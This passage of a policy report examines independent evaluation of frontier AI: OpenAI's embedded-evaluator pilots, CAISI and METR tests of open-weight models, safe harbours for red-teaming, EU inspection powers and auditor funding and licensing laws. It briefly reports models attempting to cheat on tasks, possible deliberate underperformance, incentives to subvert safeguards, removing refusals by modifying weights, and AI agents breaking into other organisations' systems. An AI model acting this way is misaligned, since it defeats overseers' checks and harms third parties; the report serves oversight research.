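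Von Arx also complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff might have raised doubts that never reached a formal report. The messages would also contain personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, so OpenAI has some reason to refuse unlimited access. It could still let evaluators read the channels about the training run they are studying.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. This is probably true, and it is more access than most outside evaluators have ever had, but it differs from what Altman promised. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented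 the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety employee, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired him and two colleagues in the autumn, and they later said they feared it was retreating from embedded evaluation. The reasons for the firings are in dispute. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Korbak therefore has both first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI treats evaluators and a grievance against the company. Transluce's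 published terms support his main point, so it does not depend on his word.

### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks into the pilot, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about its scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

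Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the negotiations, but they can compare Meinke's description with the announcement. OpenAI had offered "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, which let it decide how much to provide. But it wrote "models", in the plural, so access to one part of one model's training would be less than it had announced. By contrast, the announcement limited METR's first phase to a single training run.

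The scope matters because of the claims Apollo set out to assess. There are four:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A single bad example could refute any of the first three claims, and Apollo might find one even in a small part of one training run. Supporting the claims requires much wider access, because finding no problems in one part of training is little evidence about the rest and no evidence about how staff use the model afterwards. Nightingale was right to argue, in a memo that Faisal quotes, that such limited access would be insufficient to assess the claims. If Apollo has only that access and reports no problems, its report should provide little reassurance.

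Apollo Research had the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Chen's reaction suggests that an evaluator can lose some goodwill by speaking publicly, even when the contract allows it. As of 5 December, the two sides were still negotiating.

### Why evaluators accept

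In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside evaluators need the access of an employee to test meaningfully. It pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo then accepted less than it had asked for, and the title of its announcement mentions only a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Apollo had said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

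The argument for accepting the terms is that the alternative was probably no access. Mowshowitz points out that no one was forcing OpenAI to admit anybody, and he is glad that it chose credible partners for valuable investigations. Transluce expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, and hopes to use what it learns in the larger assessment next year. Evaluators who refuse to start until the terms are perfect may also leave the work to others who ask for less.

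A company may get credit for outside scrutiny while allowing little of it. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight, saying the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and has offered assessments by outside organisations as an alternative. Each evaluator that takes part makes this argument a little more persuasive, regardless of how much it is able to see. Transluce tries to limit this effect by saying that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and by promising to complete AEF-1's checklist in its final report. It seems that evaluators who accept restricted access should at least publish the restrictions before the results.

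### Whether anyone has to act

Even an evaluator with excellent access can only report what it finds. Apollo warned in its September principles that embedded evaluations might achieve little if the findings had little influence on companies' decisions. The terms Transluce lists do not oblige OpenAI to fix a problem, delay a release or even reply. The unredacted report does go to the Safety and Security Committee, so directors could not later claim ignorance of the findings.

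Goodfire's findings may have the most direct influence, because they go to the researchers who can change the training, but the public will find it hardest to tell whether those researchers acted on them. For the other three, OpenAI could make this clear by publishing a response to each recommendation, stating what it changed or why it rejected the recommendation. Evaluators who return, as Transluce hopes to in early 2027, could then check those responses.

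## Can a model be evaluated without its developer's consent?

An evaluator that rejects a company's terms, or is never offered any, can still download a model whose weights are public or pay to use a closed one like any other customer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order a company to give it access to a model.

### Testing a downloaded model

METR tested two DeepSeek models in early 2025 without the company's help. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (METR, 2025) found that the newer model, R1, did about as well as the best models of September 2024 when working on tasks by itself.

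In June 2025 METR compared four DeepSeek models with two from Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model attempted 131 tasks eight times. The best of them, an updated R1, had a time horizon of about 31 minutes, with a confidence interval from 13 to 64. OpenAI's o3, released two months earlier, had reached about 92 minutes. METR also found 15 attempts at cheating in the updated R1's runs, none of which earned a full score.

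METR gets much the same kind of result when a developer cooperates. But METR made little use of what public weights allow. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host models, so in practice it had black-box access. Unreliable hosting kept it from giving one Qwen model a larger computing budget. METR spent only about one working day per model on drawing out its abilities, and its setup could not reliably detect a model deliberately doing badly. DeepSeek and Alibaba imposed none of these limits, and an evaluator with more time and money could remove most of them.

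CAISI, the US government's institute, downloads the weights and runs the models on its own servers. The developer never sees the questions, which settles one of the privacy problems that Bucknall and colleagues described. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in this way. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 was five percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on a well-known public set of programming problems, but 16 points behind (44% to 60%) on PortBench, a private test of translating software into another programming language.

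DeepSeek may have trained on the public problems, or V4 may just be worse at the kind of work PortBench requires. CAISI could not check, because the training data does not come with the weights.

CAISI has its own interest in the results, since it is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones. It chose its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Still, DeepSeek cannot repeat the private tests and has to trust CAISI's scores, just as outsiders usually have to trust a developer's.

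Z.ai, another Chinese company, published no results on its GLM-5.2 model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported results on all three. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. CAISI did not test the service Z.ai runs for customers, and warns that results there could differ, especially for safeguards. Z.ai may run filters that are not part of the downloadable model. CAISI also had to infer which version customers get, and tested a compressed one because Z.ai seems to serve that.

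The refusals are also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can download the model and modify it to stop refusing. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with this modification, so its figures show only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts.

To compare GLM-5.2's abilities with those of closed American models, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed the American companies' help. An evaluator that has to wait for public weights can issue warnings only after everyone else can download the model too.

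### Testing as a customer

Anyone can buy access to most closed models, but the contract may forbid the research. Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney as companies whose terms of service often forbade it in 2024. The terms are meant to deter misuse, but a researcher who tests safeguards does much the same things as an attacker, such as asking for malware and trying to trick the model into supplying it. The company can close the researcher's account halfway through a study or threaten to sue.

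According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. It is harder to tell how much research the terms have prevented, because there is no record of the studies people were afraid to start. Stanford HAI reports that at a Stanford workshop in October 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said real examples would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection, which suggests that campaigners did not have many.

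*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), by 23 researchers and other professionals, reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. The paper asked companies to promise both protections, because a researcher with only one could still be sued or lose their account. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but the paper considered these a poor substitute because they were not independent of the companies' interests.

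More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter, released with the paper, that made the same request. The Federation of American Scientists points out that leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but few had kept the promise almost a year later.

### Could a safe harbour shelter misuse?

A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack could claim to be doing research, so the proposal would cover only researchers who follow the company's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the paper, had earlier proposed a similar protection for research on social media.

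These conditions answer the objection fairly well for lawsuits and bans, because a company can look at whether someone reported a weakness promptly or sold it. The promise also covers only how the company treats the researcher, so the model could still refuse dangerous requests. But a company may discover bad faith only after the harm is done. An outside arbiter would help, because the company would otherwise be judging the good faith of someone who had just embarrassed it, and the paper's protections are meant to hold even when research exposes a company to criticism.

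### What has changed since 2024

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which outsiders look for security flaws, launched a standard promise for organisations to adopt. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared framework that authorises good-faith testing and gives researchers legal protection. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told SecurityBrief UK that researchers "need confidence that doing the right thing won't put them at risk". HackerOne stands to gain business if more companies invite outside testing, but its framework would save researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company. The framework applies only to organisations that adopt it, so researchers still have to check whether a model's developer has done so before they test the model.

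In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers in their report to California's governor, but a recommendation gives no legal protection. At the Stanford workshop, Geiger complained that existing law makes some allowance for people who test software security but does not explicitly cover people who look for bias, discrimination or toxic output. A researcher who gets a chatbot to leak passwords could therefore be on safer legal ground than one who shows that it gives worse advice to women.

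### Whom to tell about a flaw

Software security has an established routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and the details are published after the maker has had time to repair it. AI has no equally settled routine. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that his procedure was to write a paper and post it online. If a flaw is in a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it is unclear whether he should tell the developer, those companies or all of them.

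Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for "coordinated flaw disclosure" to fill this gap. Developers would publish longer model cards, which would presumably make it easier to tell a flaw from intended behaviour. The scheme would check reports automatically where possible and include a process for settling disputes. It would cover more kinds of flaws as people found new uses for a model.

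The speakers disagreed about how much AI evaluation can borrow from software security. Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, thought that finding flaws in AI and in software was very similar. Rumman Chowdhury thought AI was harder, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the harm can be difficult to pin down. Both seem right about different flaws. A prompt that reliably makes a model reveal private data is much like a software bug, and the developer can reproduce it within minutes. But to show that a model gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, a researcher has to run many conversations and argue for what the right advice was. A process for disputes would matter most for flaws like this.

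The EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on someone else's model to report problems, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These companies may still hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on, since the supplier could charge them more or cut them off.

### The Commission's power to demand access

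US state law has begun to require audits, but the European Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The AI Act allows this to check a developer's compliance when the information the Commission has requested is insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the power became enforceable on 2 August 2026 and that the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

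The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code but is vague about the rest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under the rules, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure the model runs on. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is far more than Transluce got from OpenAI. The Commission must choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation and set a deadline. The company may not add restrictions that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

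The Commission can also order a company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which addresses the worry that the developer will learn the test questions. The evaluators would still have trouble confirming that the logging was off, but a company would risk more by lying to the Commission than by breaking a promise to a non-profit.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, commented on a draft of the rules in April. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported the broad access but wanted several changes. The Commission made some of them:

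| What Uuk asked for | What the final rules say |
|---|---|
| Experts must declare their interests | They must |
| Experts may have no current ties to any developer of general-purpose models | The Commission must take ties into account, including contracts from at least the past 12 months |
| Experts must wait 12 months before joining a developer | No waiting period |
| The Commission must remove an expert who is no longer independent | It may do so |
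| Access must cover versions without safeguards | The rules do not mention such versions, but their list of types of access is open-ended |
| The Commission must publish a summary of its findings | The chapter on evaluations contains no such duty |

The lack of a duty to publish is the most serious gap for anyone outside the Commission. The Commission could have better access than any evaluator so far, and the public might learn nothing from it. Uuk was surprisingly lenient about experts' past jobs. He proposed letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few experts are qualified, and applying stricter rules after that. For comparison, he notes that the EU's medicines agency bars experts who worked in the drug industry within the past three years.

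### Whether the Commission has used it

The Commission seems not to have evaluated a model under these powers by early December 2026, but its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, among other matters.

 

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes these requests as the Commission's first use of its enforcement powers under the Act.

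In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter to the European Council, in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the AI Act. They wanted evaluations to follow the Commission's requests for information, so they probably knew of no evaluation that had already taken place.

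The Commission may be short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It may also face a legal dispute. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that the Commission therefore has no authority over a company's internal testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Stan, however, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand the weights of a product on sale in Europe but might have to wait to examine a stronger model that the company was still testing.

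The AI Office is still working out how to use evaluators inside companies. Its *Call for participants*, published by the European Commission on 27 November, invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on what these evaluators should see, how long they should stay and when a company may redact their reports.

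## Who should pay, choose and license evaluators?

A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator can replace one it dislikes. Most proposals for reform would still send developers the bill but let somebody else make the choice. The main arrangements are these:

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Incentive for the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Please the client and get hired again | The developer can drop a strict evaluator without giving a reason |
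| Developers, through a pool | A separate body | Satisfy the body that assigns the work | Developers may gain influence over that body, or stop paying if the pool is voluntary |
| The state | The state | Serve the government's priorities | Budgets and priorities change with the government |
| Donors | The evaluator picks its subjects, if developers let it in | Study what donors care about | Donations are unpredictable |
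| Nobody pays a fee | The developer decides whom to admit | Keep the developer's goodwill | The evaluator still needs money from somewhere |

The last two rows overlap, since an evaluator that charges nothing still has to pay salaries. METR, for example, relies mostly on donations. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, who proposed a pooled fund in Tech Policy Press, think donors cannot support evaluation at the scale needed. State funding may be steadier, but Kalkar and colleagues warn that government bodies can face funding restrictions and salary caps. Salary caps are a particular problem in AI, where evaluators compete for staff with the companies they evaluate.

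### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

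Researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new auditing system, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the selected plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

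Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from getting better auditors. Plants' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters.

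The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they might work best in combination. Suppose an auditor gains g from a lenient report, mainly in future fees. A recheck happens with probability q and always exposes the leniency, which costs the auditor L. Leniency then pays only if

g > q × L

Central assignment reduces the auditor's gain from a false report (g), because the plant can no longer reward the auditor with more work. Rechecks raise the chance of getting caught (q), and the threat of losing a licence raises the penalty (L). If a fifth of audits are rechecked, the penalty has to be at least five times the gain to deter an auditor who cares only about money. A pooled fund for AI evaluation without rechecks would therefore copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

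The basic incentive is the same in AI, since a developer can also reward a lenient evaluator, but the measurements are less comparable. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again with a second instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for how deceptive a model may be. Two honest evaluators could also disagree because one was better at drawing out a model's abilities. A recheck would need the same access as the original evaluation, but a developer can save the exact version of the model and the transcripts, which is not possible with smoke.

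Random assignment is also harder when there are only a few developers and a few specialised evaluators. A team that is good at testing hacking ability may know little about biology, so somebody would have to match evaluators to jobs, and developers could lobby that person. Finally, Gujarat's plants had a regulator that could punish them for bad results. An AI developer has less reason to fix its model after a truthful report if nobody can force it to.

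### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were. The US government had designated the agencies, but the banks still chose among them. A bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

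Unlike the Gujarat study, this was not an experiment. The agencies also relied on overly optimistic assumptions about house prices, so they might have made some of the same mistakes even if investors had paid them. But the case does show that official approval of evaluators is a poor safeguard if the companies under assessment can still shop around, because a licence can establish an evaluator's competence but doesn't remove its incentive to please companies that might hire it again.

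An evaluator paid by a developer has a stronger conflict of interest if it also sells the developer other services. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, so that evaluators could not charge developers to fix the faults they find.

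### Taking the choice away from developers

In their January 2026 proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, Brundage and colleagues called for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. They also wanted a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies.

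The four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches the best current practice. The second, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The scale would help readers, who currently have to work out how much an "independent audit" means from the details of each one, but it would not help much with the question of who should pay auditors.

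Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. An evaluator that worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

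They want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which would be quick because its members are the companies with the money. But this would give developers a say in the fund's design, and a company could stop paying after an unfavorable report unless a law prevented it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into the board's trust, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

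Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies, so private auditors under government supervision should do the technical work. Because the federal body would assign the auditors, companies couldn't shop for lenient ones. The proposal's weakness is that joining is voluntary, which gives the companies with the most to hide little reason to take part.

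### The compulsory fund and its arbitrator

The November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. It concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed or officially designated bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. The paper's example is a tutoring program built on a leading company's model. With some details filled in, an evaluation of the tutor would go like this:

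1. The companies pay a fee set by law into a fund, and neither they nor the IVOs have a role in running it.
2. IVOs with expertise in both AI and education bid for the work. Each bid is a plan that states what the IVO will test, how, and what evidence it needs.
3. A committee compares the qualified bids and picks one. The tutoring company can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it cannot name a replacement.
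4. The IVO asks for records from the tutoring company and from the developer of the underlying model. If the developer refuses, it must propose an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
5. The fund pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
6. If the company disputes the findings, a second IVO that took no part in the first evaluation reviews them, and the fund pays for that too.

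The IVO may also conclude that it had too little evidence to judge. This rule is valuable because a company could otherwise pass the evaluation by withholding its worst records.

The arbitrator would be a big change from the current agreements, under which OpenAI decides what an evaluator such as Transluce can see. Arbitration would also take time. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading companies release models about two months apart on average, so a dispute over records could easily outlast the model it concerned. The scheme needs several institutions that do not exist, including the fund's administrator and a body to certify individual evaluators. The paper draws on working precedents for parts of the scheme. For example, companies must pay fees to support the PCAOB, and drug makers pay fees towards the US government's review of their products but do not choose the reviewer.

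### What the states have enacted

Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Connecticut's pilot is in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce two laws that California's governor signed in September.

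| Law | Who must undergo assessment | Who may assess | From when | How it defines independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A competent third party that the developer hires | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; payment does not depend on the result |
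| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs that a state agency designates | The agency must set the criteria by 1 January 2028 | No operational or management dependence on the company; payment does not depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors only, for audits of compliance with state law | 1 January 2029 | No tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, plus specific bans |
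| Connecticut pilot | Volunteers | Up to five approved IVOs | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | Each applicant submits its own policies on independence and conflicts |

The Illinois law passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes away. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

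An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, mostly whether the developer has written and followed a safety framework that covers certain subjects. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so a company that promises less could pass more easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as banks did with rating agencies. The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the auditor would still have an interest in being hired again.

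California has more detailed rules for auditors, but these two laws do not require anyone to hire one. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from discussing jobs with the company during the audit. It also bars anyone who worked on the audit's subject for the company in the previous 12 months from taking part. Legislators dropped a rule in an earlier version that would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job the day after it ends. The law lets licensed accountants follow their profession's own standards instead.

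The registration rule in California's AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a research group that tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack would probably not have to register. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had complained that the field was still developing and audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*.

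SB 813 expressly allows IVOs to charge market rates to the companies they assess. Companies may want an assessment to show to customers or a court, but the law gives them less legal protection than its sponsors first intended. Under an early version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence and does not settle the case. This seems wise while nobody knows how reliable the audits are.

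Connecticut also encourages verification by letting a company present it as evidence if somebody sues over an injury or property damage that the verification covered. The company can't do this if the state brings the case, or if the company acted recklessly or misled the IVO.

Under the act, each applicant to become an IVO proposes which risks it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the state approves up to five applicants. This gives the experts a larger role than Fathom, a donor-funded non-profit that promotes IVOs, suggests when it says that the state sets the safety goals and independent experts check them. A company could look for the IVO with the most lenient definition of acceptable risk. The state can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent because of a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This gives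 IVOs a reason not to be lenient, but the state can act on this ground only after the harm has happened.

### The federal bills

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the bill would divide developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations by size. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months, would need an independent audit every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. Kalkar and colleagues report that the IVO would assess them every six months.

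The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This goes further than Illinois, because a company could fail even if it kept all its promises. Companies that broke the law could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and write the rules on their conflicts of interest and funding. Summaries of the bill differ on what independence would require. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* says that an IVO would have to be independent of the AI industry, whereas the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* mentions independence from the client. An evaluator partly owned by a client's rival might be independent of the client but not of the industry.

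*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for establishing this official in one line of its definitions. Without enough money and staff, the office might approve IVOs on paperwork alone. The bill was before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

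An earlier draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have had CAISI license IVOs and required audits of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic who called its auditing regime "aggressive". The draft would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Evaluators would be more willing to publish harsh findings if companies couldn't sue them, but the protection would also cover an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

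### What Europe asks of evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use external evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. None of these conditions covers who pays the evaluator or what other ties it has, although the Commission must consider both when it appoints its own experts. The exception for developers that find nobody qualified is reasonable while experts are scarce, but a developer might also find nobody because it offered unattractive terms.

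The EU already has something close to a licence for evaluators of some other AI products. The AI Act requires a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has designated, to check certain high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics. The notified body must be independent of both the company and its competitors, which is stricter than what AEF-1 requires. But the company can generally choose which notified body to use, the same feature that caused trouble with credit ratings.

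### Would licensing invite capture?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A body that licenses AI evaluators would need technical advice, and much of the expertise is in AI companies. California's SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Those engineers know what a realistic test looks like, but they could argue for tests their employers will pass.

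Evaluators could capture the system too. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that would seek accreditation, want the evaluation field to set up its own accreditation programme. Established evaluators might write requirements that suit their own methods and keep out newcomers. Connecticut's pilot has only five places, so each applicant has an interest in how the state judges the others.

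Kalkar and colleagues would have one body write standards, another license evaluators and recheck a sample of their work, and the fund's administrator assign the evaluations. Licences would cover specific kinds of work, so approval to test classroom software would not allow an IVO to assess cyberattacks. Separating these roles would make it harder for a company to control the whole process by influencing one office. It would do less to counter evaluators' shared outlook, since all these bodies would recruit from the same small community.

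The objection is a good reason to publish the licensing criteria and keep companies out of individual assignments. It is a weaker reason to have no licensing, because developers already choose most of their evaluators and set the terms. A captured licensing body could still be worse than none if the public trusted its approval, as investors trusted AAA ratings. A partial remedy, suggested by the rechecks in Gujarat, is to have somebody outside the licensing body repeat some evaluations and publish the differences, so that outsiders could see whether licensed evaluators were too lenient.

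### Harms below the threshold

Kalkar and colleagues also object that these schemes concentrate on catastrophes. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state's compulsory audit would not check whether a model used to screen job applicants unfairly rejects thousands of older people. The same model might be harmless when it drafts emails, so Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine particular uses as well as the model itself.

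Other laws, such as those against discrimination at work, already apply to many everyday harms. But the organisation using an AI system may not have the information needed to investigate it. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency did not provide all of it on time, which delayed later audits. A law requiring developers to share information with evaluators of their customers' products would help in such cases.

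The criticism is fair for Illinois and the federal bills but less so for the voluntary schemes. Connecticut's pilot covers personal injury, property damage and loss of privacy, and SB 813 does not limit IVOs to catastrophic risks. But companies can ignore both schemes, and an employer whose hiring software treats applicants unfairly has little reason to volunteer.

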